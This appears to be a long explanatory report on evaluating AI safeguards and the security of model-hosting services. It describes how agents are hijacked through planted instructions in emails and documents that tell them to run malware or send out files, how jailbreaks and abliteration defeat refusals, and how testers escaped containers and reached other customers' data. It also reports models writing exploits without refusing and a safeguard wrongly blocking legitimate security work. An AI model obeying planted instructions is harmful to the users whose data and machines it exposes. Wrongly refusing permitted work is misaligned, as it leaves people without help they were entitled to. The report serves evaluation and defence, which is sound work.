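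Evaluators can also measure safeguards by how much money or effort it takes to defeat them. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, compares what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each of four leading models reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Such measures are useful when determined experts can eventually defeat every model. AISI's jailbreak of GPT-5.5 took six hours of work, and a safeguard that raised this to six weeks would be a large improvement even though the jailbreak still worked.

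OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of requests not refused fell from 41% to 8.5%, almost a factor of five. OpenAI both trained the model and chose the attacks, so a similar result from an outside evaluator would be stronger evidence.

### Why GLM-5.2 refused questions but wrote exploits

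CAISI also gave the deployed models ten tasks from ExploitBench, the benchmark of browser exploits, and counted how many messages each model completed, up to a maximum of 300, before it refused or a filter blocked it. GLM-5.2 never refused. Ten tasks are a small sample, but a model that refused more than 31% of such tasks would have less than a 2.5% chance of refusing none of the ten.

The contrast with the 30 requests arises because writing exploits is dual-use, meaning it serves both defenders and attackers. A browser developer might want an exploit for a newly repaired flaw to find out how urgently users need the update, and a criminal might want the same exploit to attack people who haven't installed it. Both could send the model the same text, and the model can't check who wrote it. GLM-5.2's refusals seem to depend largely on whether the user states a malicious purpose, and the ExploitBench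 tasks don't state one.

The stated purpose may not fully explain the results, because the two tests also differ in form. Each of the 30 requests calls for one answer, while an ExploitBench task involves a long series of commands. GLM-5.2 might be less likely to refuse once it is working with tools, whatever the purpose. An evaluator could check this by adding an openly malicious purpose to the ten exploit tasks and removing the malicious purpose from the 30 requests. If GLM-5.2 then refused the exploit tasks and answered the 30 requests, the stated purpose would be the main cause.

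Kimi K3 also attempted exploit development and network attacks when UK AISI and CAISI tested it. The institutes did not report a separate test with openly malicious requests, so it is unclear whether Kimi K3 has the same gap as GLM-5.2 or rarely refuses either kind of request.

A provider could close the gap by refusing all work on exploits, but this would also block defenders. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that when Hugging Face investigated its July 2026 break-in, safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable models misclassified the company's reverse engineering as an attempt to write an exploit and blocked it. Hugging Face used open-weight models instead.

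CAISI's 30 requests could not have revealed excessive refusal because all of them are malicious. A system that refused every question about computer security would get a perfect score. To detect excessive refusal, an evaluator needs a matching set of legitimate requests and should report how often the system refuses requests in each set.

OpenAI asked outside advisers which security work its models should help with. They recommended that authorised vulnerability research stay available when it concerns the user's own software, open-source code or a laboratory system, and when the output is defensive, such as a test that a patch works. They thought some advanced defensive work was too sensitive to offer to everyone but important for verified defenders. Identity checks can distinguish a developer from a criminal who sends the same request, which a filter that examines only the request cannot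 do. However, these checks require accounts, so they don't cover people who run downloaded model weights.

### Planting instructions in an agent's data

Agent hijacking is a form of prompt injection, an attack that inserts instructions into the text a model reads. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025) describes the centre's early tests, in which each scenario paired a user's task with an attacker's.

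CAISI began with AgentDojo, a free test developed at ETH Zurich that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging program Slack and a bank. CAISI then added attacker tasks with more serious consequences. In one, the planted text tells the agent to download and run a program from an untrusted address, which would let the attacker take over the user's computer. In another, it tells the agent to send all of the user's cloud files to a stranger. CAISI advises reporting success separately for each attacker task, because an average gives a harmless email to a stranger the same weight as stolen files.

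CAISI later built HijackEval, the private simulated-office benchmark it used on GLM-5.2. The benchmark pairs each of four attacker tasks with each of three channels for the planted text (emails, calendar entries and documents), which gives 12 combinations. CAISI tries 31 public attacks on each model and selects the most effective one for each combination. It selects the attacks on one set of scenarios and measures their success rate on another.

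The separate sets prevent CAISI from mistaking luck for a strong attack. Suppose all 31 attacks have a true success rate of 10%, and an evaluator tries each of them on 30 scenarios. Each attack succeeds three times on average, but there is a better than even chance that at least one succeeds seven or more times. In that case, if the evaluator reported the best attack's result from these scenarios, she would put its success rate at 23% or higher, though it would succeed on only about 10% of new scenarios.

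None of the public attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2 in the final measurement. An attack can fail because the agent recognises the planted instruction or because the agent lacks the skill to carry it out. HijackEval helps distinguish these cases by recording partial as well as full completion of the attacker's task.

CAISI then used an automated system to search for attacks suited to each model. The system tried candidate attacks one at a time, and CAISI plotted the success rate of the best attack so far against the number tried. CAISI ran the search five times per model, because a search may find a strong attack early by luck. GLM-5.2 seemed to withstand more candidates than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the closed American models. The search covered only one attacker task and one channel, so this result is less general than the one for public attacks.

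### From DeepSeek to the models of late 2026

In CAISI's 2025 evaluation, agents based on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than those based on leading American models. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details.

The ratio alone doesn't show how often the attacks worked. A twelvefold ratio could mean 12% against 1%, or 96% against 8%. If it compares average success rates, the American rate was at most 8.3%, because twelve times anything higher would exceed 100%.

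GLM-5.2's results from 2026 are a better guide to what a Chinese open-weight model can achieve, but they do not apply to all later models. In December 2026 the AI safety company Gray Swan launched a public tracker that includes a hijacking test with up to 15 attacks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports attack success rates of 2.3% against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open model from the American company Nvidia. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a rate of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. The worst result belongs to an American model, so a company's home country is a poor substitute for testing its model.

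Closed models also differ widely, even when they come from the same developer. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, reported these results from July:

| Model | Developer | Hijacked within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
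| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% |

GPT-5.6 Sol was better than GPT-5.5 at cyberattacks but hardly any better at resisting hijacking, so skill at cyberattacks evidently does not make a model harder to hijack.

Results from different developers' safety documents are harder to compare. VentureBeat pointed out in June 2026 that Anthropic published results from a benchmark by Gray Swan and AISI and from its own browser test, while OpenAI used an internal test of connectors, the links between a model and outside services. Results also depend on how the attack reaches the model. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes low failure rates when testers typed malicious instructions into the chat and higher ones when the instructions arrived through tools and outside content, so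 a figure for chat alone would be a poor basis for letting an agent read email.

### How attack rates rise with effort

A low success rate applies only to the attacks the evaluator tried, and a real attacker may try better ones. In CAISI's tests with AgentDojo, the strongest existing attack hijacked an agent based on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 11% of scenarios. Testers from CAISI and AISI then used some of AgentDojo's office tasks to develop attacks specifically for that model. They tried these on office tasks they had held back, and the best new attack succeeded in 81% of scenarios. The new attacks also worked in the travel, Slack and banking environments, so an attacker may not need to know much about the victim's system.

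Public competitions bring in far more attackers than an institute employs. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes one in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models. Every model was hijacked at least once, some much more often than others. Attacks that worked on the more resistant models were also likely to work on the weaker ones, but the reverse was less common. An evaluator with little time could therefore learn more about a new model by reusing attacks that worked on a resistant model than by reusing those that worked only on weaker ones.

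A hijacker who can try repeatedly is more likely to succeed, just as a model is when it gets several attempts at a capability task. A single attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeded in 20.0% of scenarios. If every scenario had the same probability and the attempts were independent, the second figure would be 38%, so the risk is probably concentrated in certain scenarios. For example, if each attempt had a 15.5% chance of success in a fifth of the scenarios and no chance in the rest, one attempt would succeed 3.1% of the time and 15 attempts about 18%.

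This concentration lets a defender identify the vulnerable kinds of task and require a person's approval for them. It gives less protection against an attacker who doesn't care who the victim is. If the 3.1% rate carried over to real mailboxes, one malicious email to each of 10,000 users would hijack about 310 of their agents.

### Safeguards that the host can remove

CAISI measured GLM-5.2's low compliance rate by prompting the model with its refusal training intact. But whoever hosts an open-weight model on their own server can remove the refusals, for example by altering the weights with a technique called abliteration. CAISI therefore treats its results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model.

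A criminal who hosts the model benefits from removing its refusals, but a company that hosts it as an email agent has good reason to preserve the agent's resistance to planted instructions. GLM-5.2's hijacking results are therefore more likely to hold on an honest company's server than its refusal results are on a criminal's. The company should still repeat the hijacking test after any further training, which could accidentally weaken that resistance. It could also add its own filters.

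Closed models keep their system-level safeguards only while the weights stay secret. Misuse tests and hijacking tests don't examine the provider's servers and staff accounts, which an intruder could use to reach the weights.

These tests don't examine how well a provider protects customers' stored data either. A hijacked agent that leaks HijackEval's invented emails has not broken into a provider's storage. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* explains that CAISI ran DeepSeek's models from downloaded weights in the 2025 evaluation. CAISI therefore never tested DeepSeek's own service, and the database that DeepSeek had left open to the internet in January 2025 could not have affected the results.

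## Assessing the security of the hosting service

Service assessments examine the servers, accounts and staff behind a model, using a procedure from ordinary IT security. *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), which practitioners usually call NIST SP 800-115, sets out this procedure for US federal agencies. The procedure combines testing a system, examining its documents and settings, and interviewing the people who run it.

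### Assets, attackers and written permission

A hypothetical company hosts AI models for hospitals on machines it rents from a larger cloud company. It serves an open-weight model and its own model, whose weights are secret. The assessor begins by listing what an attacker might want.

| Asset | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|
| Model weights | Copy the secret model and run it without filters, or replace either model with an altered version |
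| Prompts and outputs | Read patients' details in stored conversations |
| Credentials | Use a hospital's API key at its expense, or use an administrator's password to reach everything else |
| Availability | Overload or shut down the service while hospitals depend on it |

The assessor and the provider then agree on which attackers to consider, because each one needs a different test. Testers imitating an outsider get little more than the service's internet addresses. Those imitating a dishonest employee get an ordinary staff account and the knowledge that comes with it. Those imitating a customer buy an account and try to reach other customers' data. Scarfone and colleagues recommend testing from outside first, because testers who have already seen the internal network have an advantage that a real outsider would lack.

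Testers should have a signed plan before they start. It lists the systems they may attack, those they must leave alone, the permitted methods and hours, and the rules for handling any data they find. If part of the service runs on someone else's network, the network's owner usually has to consent in writing too. Large cloud companies now give much of this consent in advance, through published rules on what their customers may test. The plan also covers emergencies. For example, if testers find traces of a real intruder, they should report them at once and stop work on the affected machines until a named person lets them continue.

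The agreed scope of a security test can leave out the route that a real attacker would take. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) gives the example of LastPass, a company that stores people's passwords. The break-in there began on an employee's personal computer, where the attacker used a flaw in media software for which a fix had existed for more than two years. A test limited to the company's own servers would have missed this route.

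### From design review to retest

The assessors first review the design by reading network diagrams, firewall rules and lists of accounts. They look for mistakes such as a rule that lets the whole internet reach the conversation database. This review rarely disrupts the service. According to Scarfone and colleagues, it is also better than hands-on testing at finding weaknesses in policy and configuration.

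A good design doesn't help if staff ignore it, so the assessors also check that the controls operate. A control is any measure meant to reduce a security risk, such as a rule that the company deletes the accounts of departing staff within a day. An assessor might pick 25 people who left in the past six months and compare their leaving dates with the account records. If the company is late in one case out of 20, a sample of 25 will contain no late case 28% of the time (0.95^25). With a sample of 60, this falls to 5%.

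Next, the testers try to get in. They scan for machines and programs that respond, and check the program versions against databases of known vulnerabilities. Automated scanners often report flaws that don't exist, and they miss dangers that arise only when several flaws combine. The testers therefore try to exploit the flaws they find. Each success may give them access to new machines, which they then scan. To avoid causing harm, they can stop once the next step is clearly possible. In the hospital example, they could read a conversation they had created themselves instead of a patient's.

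The provider also has to decide whether to warn its IT staff about a test. Staff who know can help prevent damage, but they may tighten settings beforehand and loosen them afterwards. In a covert test, only senior managers know. This shows whether the staff notice an intruder, but the testers have to work slowly to avoid detection, so the test costs more and usually finds fewer flaws.

After the test, the assessors look for the cause of each problem. The provider can close an exposed database in a minute, but the same mistake will probably recur if any engineer can open one to the internet without a second person's approval. Once the provider has fixed the problem, the assessors repeat the successful attack, preferably with variations, to check that the fix works. The person who made the fix shouldn't be the only one to check it.

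In 2008, Scarfone and colleagues suggested that one penetration test a year may be enough, with cheaper scans in between, because penetration tests are costly and risky. But a host that changes its software every week may need to test major changes as they happen.

### How a severity score is built

Most testers rate flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives each flaw a score from 0 to 10. Suppose a faulty page lets anyone on the internet read the hospitals' conversations without logging in, but not change or delete them. Version 3.1 of CVSS calculates how easy the flaw is to exploit by multiplying four values by a constant:

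Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89

The four values mean that the attacker can work over the internet, needs no special conditions, needs no account, and needs no action by a user. The impact depends on the loss of confidentiality (*C*), integrity (*I*) and availability (*A*). A high loss counts as 0.56 and no loss as 0:

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − *C*)(1 − *I*)(1 − *A*)] = 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60

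The sum is 7.48, which CVSS rounds up to 7.5. (The formula differs slightly for flaws that also affect other components.) Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 count as high, and scores of 9.0 or more as critical. If the attacker needed an ordinary customer account, the third value would fall from 0.85 to 0.62 and the score would fall to 6.5, which is medium. If the attacker needed no account and could also alter the data and shut the page down, the score would be 9.8.

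The score would still be 7.5 if the page exposed only conversations invented for a sales demonstration. CVSS lets an organisation adjust the score by multiplying the confidentiality value by 1.5 where secrecy matters greatly and by 0.5 where it matters little, which gives 9.3 for the hospitals and 5.7 for the demonstration. Many reports give only the unadjusted score. Version 4.0, published in 2023, replaces this formula with a table based on expert rankings, so a report should also state which version the testers used.

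A vulnerability's severity score does not measure how likely attackers are to exploit it. RAND counted almost 30,000 vulnerabilities with scores of 9 or higher in a decade, or about eight a day. A database compiled by security practitioners listed at least 186 vulnerabilities, of any severity, that were discovered in 2022 and that attackers had used. Adding up the scores of separate flaws also does not give their combined severity. One minor flaw might reveal the names of staff accounts and another might allow unlimited password guesses, and together they could give an attacker control of the service.

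### What a clean report is worth

Testers sometimes find nothing. If a service has *k* flaws, and the testers find each one independently with probability *p*, the chance that they find none is

(1 − *p*)^*k*

If the service has three flaws, a good team with *p* = 0.6 would produce a clean report 6% of the time, and a weak or hurried team with *p* = 0.2 would do so 51% of the time.

The value of a clean report therefore depends on who did the testing. Suppose that before the test, a hospital thinks the service is equally likely to have three flaws or none. A clean report from the good team lowers the probability of three flaws from 50% to 6% (0.064 / 1.064), while one from the weak team lowers it only to 34% (0.512 / 1.512).

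A team's chances of finding different flaws are rarely independent. A team that doesn't understand the software that serves the model may miss every flaw in it, so clean reports are more common than testers' average skill would suggest. If half of all teams find each flaw with probability *p* = 0.6 and the other half with *p* = 0.2, 29% of reports on services with three flaws will be clean. Putting the average of 0.4 into the formula gives only 22%.

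A provider can estimate *p* by hiring two teams that work separately. Suppose team A finds eight flaws and team B finds six, four of which A also found. Team A found four of B's six, so its *p* is about two thirds, and its eight flaws are probably two thirds of a total of 12. Together the teams found ten, so they missed about two. The true number missed is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the same easy flaws and miss the same hard ones.

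Most customers never see enough detail to do such a calculation. They should at least ask how many days the testers worked, what they were allowed to attack, and whether they could see the source code.

### Audits, certificates and other evidence

A hospital can't normally send its own testers into a host's network, so it relies on documents that the host provides.

| Evidence | Who checks what | Period | What it may leave out |
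|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type I | An accounting firm checks whether the host has designed suitable controls | A single date | Whether staff follow the controls |
| SOC 2 Type II | An accounting firm also checks samples of records to see whether the controls operated | Usually 3 to 12 months | Suppliers and systems outside the host's description |
| ISO/IEC 27001 certificate | A certification body checks how the organisation manages security risks | Three years, with yearly audits | Products outside the certificate's scope, and how well particular machines resist attack |
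| FedRAMP authorisation | An independent assessor tests controls that the US government requires of cloud services | An initial assessment, then continuing monitoring | Versions of the product that the government doesn't use |
| Penetration-test summary | Hired testers try to break into agreed systems | Often one to a few weeks | Excluded systems, failed attempts and technical details |
| Bug bounty | Outside researchers earn money for flaws they report | Continuous | Parts that nobody examined, and attacks by staff |
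| Red-team exercise | Hired attackers pursue a goal, such as copying the weights, usually without warning most staff | Weeks or months | Flaws away from the route they took |

SOC 2 is a reporting standard from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The host writes the description of its system and the list of controls. The report must cover security, but the host chooses whether it also covers availability, confidentiality, privacy and the accuracy of processing. A host could therefore have a SOC 2 report that doesn't cover privacy, which would matter to a hospital using the service. The report may also exclude the cloud company that owns the machines, in which case the hospital needs that company's report as well.

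A Type II report that lists several failures can be better evidence than a Type I report that lists none. The failures show that the auditor checked how the controls worked over several months, and the hospital can ask whether the host has fixed them. A lack of bug-bounty reports is much weaker evidence, since it could mean that the service is secure, that the rewards are too small or that few people looked for bugs.

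These documents also complement each other. An auditor might confirm that a host reviews its firewall rules every month but miss a dangerous rule that a penetration tester might find. The tester, however, might not learn that the monthly reviews had stopped.

### RAND's five security levels

These documents don't normally state how strong an attacker the host could withstand. RAND's five security levels are the main attempt to do so for model weights. Each level describes the protection needed against a stronger class of attacker than the one below, and includes the measures of all lower levels.

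| Level | Attackers the system can probably stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | A second proof of identity at login, records of access |
| SL2 | Professionals who make opportunistic or moderate efforts | Weights only on servers, outside reviews, a bug bounty |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and malicious insiders | Several people's approval for sensitive access, an elite red team |
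| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, FedRAMP's High standard, repeated attempts to steal the weights |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone |

To decide which measures belong at which level, RAND compiled 38 ways of stealing weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff and raiding a building. With help from experts, it rated how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each method, on a scale from 1 to 5. RAND generally placed a defence at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for the method that the defence blocks. Eight methods were infeasible for the three weaker classes but feasible for at least one of the two strongest.

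The limit on outgoing data works by making large weights slow to steal. If a model fills two terabytes and the hardware lets out only one megabyte a second, a thief needs 23 days to copy it, which gives the defenders time to notice. Some of the experts considered this measure highly effective and cheap, while others thought it wouldn't work and would severely hamper legitimate use.

RAND requires two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an attacker has a 50% chance of getting through each layer, the chance of getting through all of them is 25%, 6% and 0.4% respectively. The calculation fails if the layers share a weakness, such as one administrator who can switch them all off.

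The levels rest on expert judgement, and the experts agreed much less about the higher ones. Some believed that the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND describes its lists of measures as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, so a host can claim to meet SL3 without having passed any outside examination. The levels also cover only the theft of weights, so a host could meet SL4 and still leave the hospitals' conversations exposed.

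Developers have to change how they work to meet even the lower security levels. In *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the speaker says that AI developers sometimes still keep model weights on researchers' laptops. A developer that does this falls short of RAND's SL2 measures.

### From a scale to standards and designs

In 2024 RAND wrote that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and much of the later work aims to change that. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, proposes a national effort to reach SL5. The proposal builds on RAND's definitions and divides the work into hardware, software, people, facilities and integrated security operations. IFP wants the White House to coordinate government agencies over two to three years.

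*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) presents the first version of a standard for AI data centres. It argues that AI developers need rules that fit their particular work, preserve as much productivity as possible, and can change as technology does.

RAND followed in August with *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), a design for data centres that run trained models but do not train new ones. Its systems are strictly separated and connected by data diodes, devices that let data travel in only one direction. Engineers would use mathematical proofs to check the most important components. RAND now says that proven technologies are sufficient to build such a centre. This is compatible with its 2024 verdict, because the design gives up much of what an ordinary service needs: it limits connections, fixes the software and lets few people enter. RAND recommends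 it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, so the hospitals' host could hardly adopt it for its everyday service. The next step is detailed design and prototypes, so nobody has yet tested the idea against a capable attacker.

Attackers can copy an AI developer's progress without stealing its weights, by stealing the methods and design knowledge that improve its AI systems. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) adapts the five levels to these insights and identifies 44 ways to steal them. Limiting outgoing data does little to prevent this, because a few lines of code or a short conversation may be enough to reveal an insight. The main defence is to divide the knowledge so that few people know all of it, but this makes ordinary research harder.

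### How capability results trigger security requirements

Model weights become more attractive to thieves as the model becomes more capable, so developers' safety frameworks use capability evaluations to decide how much protection a model needs. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body of AI developers. Its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) finds that most cyber thresholds concern a model's ability either to greatly help people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks or to carry out whole attacks without human help.

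Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under the stricter security of its AI Safety Level 3, because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It tightened its protection of the weights, for example by limiting outgoing data and requiring a second person's approval for sensitive access. These measures were meant to stop groups such as organised criminals, but not the most capable states or sophisticated insiders. Anthropic's level 3 therefore differs from RAND's SL3, which covers insiders. The Frontier Model Forum recorded in February 2026 that Anthropic's threshold for cyber security was the ability to significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive attacks.

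The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds. A model reaches "High" in cyber security if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards and security controls in place before release. A model reaches "Critical" if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. At that level, the requirements also apply during development, because someone could steal the model before its release.

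Both companies revise their frameworks, so anyone claiming to have met one should state which version. The thresholds also leave room for judgement. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers have not agreed on what counts as "significant" help or as state-of-the-art protection for a target. A model that completes AISI's Zero Energy range might cross one company's threshold but not another's.

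A developer could correctly conclude that its model needs protection against criminal groups and still leave an old copy of the weights on a forgotten server.

### Why there is no single security score

Hosting services are harder to compare than models, which can all be given the same benchmark tasks, because each service has different machines, staff, customers and secrets. Counting known flaws doesn't solve this problem, because the count depends on how hard the testers looked. A host that pays for three thorough tests a year will probably have more known flaws than one that pays for none.

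An average over different kinds of defence would also mislead, because an attacker needs only one way in. Suppose there are ten independent routes to the weights, and route *i* works with probability *qᵢ*. The chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − *q*₁)(1 − *q*₂) … (1 − *q*₁₀)

If nine attack routes each work 1% of the time and a tenth works 50% of the time, the average is 5.9%, but an attacker who tries them all succeeds 54% of the time. Closing the nine difficult routes lowers this to 50%, while closing the easy one lowers it to 9%. RAND makes the same point about its categories of attack: extra spending on software security doesn't make up for a door that anyone can open or an employee who takes bribes.

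Nobody knows these probabilities for a real service. An evaluator can't repeat a state's espionage campaign against the same host a hundred times, as she can a model's attempt at a puzzle. Attackers also choose their targets and change their methods, so a host's past record is a poor guide to what would happen if it acquired a more valuable model.

Customers can compare hosts on specific questions. A hospital could ask two hosts whether outside testers tried to reach another customer's conversations in the past year, how long they tried, what they found and whether they retested the repairs. The answers may favour one host for protecting conversations and the other for staying available, and the hospital has to decide which matters more.

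## Testing for weaknesses specific to services that host AI models

A company that hosts AI models can make the same mistakes as any web company, such as leaving a database open or software unpatched, but its work also creates risks that most web companies don't have. It may run model files uploaded by strangers on chips shared by many customers. It may store recent prompts in processed form to save time. It usually sends answers a few letters at a time, and it calculates them from weights that it may want to keep secret. Researchers have tested what an outsider can gain from each of these practices.

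### An open database at DeepSeek

In January 2025, soon after DeepSeek's R1 model drew worldwide attention, the cloud-security company Wiz examined DeepSeek's public-facing systems. It found about 30 internet addresses, most of which led to harmless pages such as the chatbot and the API documentation, but within minutes it also found a database that anyone could open without a password. The database held more than a million log entries dating back to 6 January, including users' chats, API keys and details of internal systems. A visitor could control the database as well as read it, so the flaw would score about 9.8 out of 10 under CVSS 3.1.

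Wiz does not mention asking DeepSeek for permission. It says that it ran no intrusive queries beyond listing what the database contained, and that DeepSeek promptly secured the database after Wiz contacted the company. Wiz does not establish whether anyone else had already accessed it, but others may well have, since the search took only minutes.

The missing password was unrelated to R1's ability to attack other computers, and CAISI's later tests of downloaded weights provided no information about the database. A company could have avoided the unprotected database by hosting R1's weights itself, but its R1 agents would have been just as easy to hijack.

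### Keeping customers' models apart

Tenant isolation keeps one customer of a shared service from reaching another's data. An assessor can test it with two accounts of her own, by storing data in one and trying to reach it from the other.

Isolation is hard for hosts that accept uploaded models, because some model files can contain programs. Files saved in pickle, a common format for storing objects in the programming language Python, can run code as soon as someone loads them. A host that loads a pickled model from a stranger may therefore run that person's code.

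In 2024, Wiz published security tests of Hugging Face that it describes as joint work with the company. Wiz uploaded a model containing its own code, which ran on a cluster of machines that other customers also used. Weak settings on the cluster gave Wiz wider permissions, which it could have used to reach other customers' private models. In Spaces, Hugging Face's service for hosting AI applications, Wiz found that one customer could overwrite other customers' ready-to-run applications in an internal store.

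Hugging Face writes that it has resolved all the issues related to the exploit. It had already been scanning pickle files for danger, but it still ran the suspicious ones because so many people depended on the format. It considered banning pickle but instead kept the scans and warnings, isolated the machines that run models more strictly, and promoted safetensors, a safer format. Hugging Face also adopted Wiz's commercial products, so both companies had a reason to present the collaboration as a success. These fixes did not prevent the break-in of July 2026.

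Pickle files remain common. Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) calls them a pervasive security issue and offers a tool that lets a file load only components from an approved list. A month later VirusTotal (2025), a service that checks files for malware, announced that it was connecting its analysis to Hugging Face's collection of models. These tools reduce the number of hostile files, but a scanner can miss a new attack technique, so a host still has to plan for a hostile file getting through.

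Replicate, another hosting company, lets customers upload a model packaged with its own software, so an attacker doesn't need a special file format. Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models* describes how the researchers ran their own code there and reached a queue holding many customers' prompts and results. To demonstrate this access, they intercepted a request from a second account of their own and changed the answer. Wiz told Replicate in January 2024, and neither company mentions an agreement before the testing.

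*Shared network vulnerability disclosure*, by Replicate staff nickstenning, philandstuff and zeke (2024), explains what went wrong. Replicate knew that some internal traffic was unencrypted, but thought that isolating customers' containers gave it time to fix this. It had overlooked that each customer's container shared a network with a trusted Replicate program, so the isolation did not make up for the missing encryption. Replicate removed the containers' network privileges on 2 February 2024 and had encrypted all traffic from them by 20 February. It found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

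Large cloud companies face the same problem. Google's Vertex AI runs parts of its service in "tenant projects", which Google owns. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research group, considers these projects important to examine because they connect Google's infrastructure with the customer's resources. Expert Insights' *Google Vertex AI Flaw Let Attackers Hijack Models And Run Malicious Code* (2026) describes a flaw, now fixed, that Unit 42 found in the Python library for using the service. An attacker could have hijacked another organisation's model upload and run code in its cloud environment, without access to the victim's project or a mistake by the victim. A test limited to Google's servers could have missed the flaw because it was in the library.

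### Flaws in the software that serves models

Many hosts depend on the same few programs. An inference server loads the weights and passes customers' requests to the chips, while other software connects the chips to the containers in which the models run. A flaw in one of these programs can affect many hosts at once, even if each has configured its own machines carefully.

*Breaking Out Of The AI Cage*, a conference talk by two Wiz researchers (Ben-Sasson and Riancho, 2025), lists Nvidia's inference server Triton and the model-serving program Ollama among the products Wiz had examined for vulnerabilities. Its main example is Nvidia's Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to Nvidia's chips. The toolkit checked that certain file locations were safe before using them, but the locations could change between the check and the use. A customer who supplied a specially built container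 could therefore reach the files of the machine running it.

Ben-Sasson and Riancho used the flaw to get back into Replicate. They found the password to the central queue among the machine's files, and could again have read or altered customers' prompts and answers. A retest of the 2024 flaw would probably have confirmed that Replicate had fixed it, even though many customers' prompts still passed through one queue, which the researchers had found a new way to reach.

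At Paperspace, a service of the cloud company DigitalOcean, the same flaw exposed credentials for a cluster of more than 700 machines. An attacker could have used these to obtain customers' models, source code and secrets. The researchers reported their findings to all three companies and worked with them on fixes. Nvidia fixed the toolkit in version 1.16.2.

The repair protects a host only after the host installs it, so an assessor should record the version of every component that serves the models. A clean test from before a flaw was discovered gives little assurance, since the testers would have had to discover the flaw themselves. Ben-Sasson and Riancho advise hosts to add a stronger barrier than containers, such as a separate virtual machine for each customer.

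### Detecting a shared prompt cache

A model has to process the whole prompt before it can write its first token. If two prompts begin with the same text, the calculations for that part are the same, so many services cache the results and reuse them to save time and money. But if customers share the cache, an unusually fast answer can reveal that someone else recently sent a prompt with the same beginning.

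Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers for such caches in September and October 2024. They sent only prompts of their own through the providers' APIs, so they didn't have to break into anything. The test for sharing between customers works as follows:

1. One account sends a prompt of 5,000 random letters, so that the service may store it. The researchers repeat this request up to 25 times.
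2. A second account sends a prompt with the same first 4,750 letters and a different ending. The researchers ask for an answer of only one token and record how long it takes.
3. For comparison, they time a completely new random prompt of the same length, which cannot be in the cache.
4. They collect 250 times of each kind in random order, so that a busy period at the provider affects both kinds equally.
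5. They test whether the answers to the repeated prompts arrived faster than chance could explain.

For the last step, Gu and colleagues use the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. Let *F*(*t*) be the share of repeated prompts that the service answers within time *t*, and *G*(*t*) the same share for new prompts. The test looks for the time at which the repeated prompts are furthest ahead:

*D* = max over *t* of [*F*(*t*) − *G*(*t*)]

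Without a cache, *D* should be small. For two groups of *n* times each, the probability that chance alone produces a gap of at least *D* is approximately

*p* ≈ e^(−*nD*²)

Suppose the service answers 60% of the repeated prompts within 0.3 seconds but 20% of the new ones, and the gap is no larger at any other cutoff time. Then *D* is 0.4 and *p* is e^(−40), or about 4 in a billion billion. The researchers required *p* to be below one in 100 million, which corresponds to a gap of about 27 percentage points, and used a stricter threshold when they tested the same service several times. Even a hundred tests at the basic threshold would have at most a one-in-a-million chance of producing a false accusation.

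The researchers began with a single account, then tried two accounts in the same organisation where possible, and finally two unrelated accounts. Eight of the 17 providers had a detectable cache, and seven of these shared it across all users of at least one model. OpenAI was one of the seven because of a model that turns text into numbers for search. Its chat model shared a cache only within an organisation, as did Anthropic's. Both companies had documented this, so the researchers could confirm that the test was right in these two cases.

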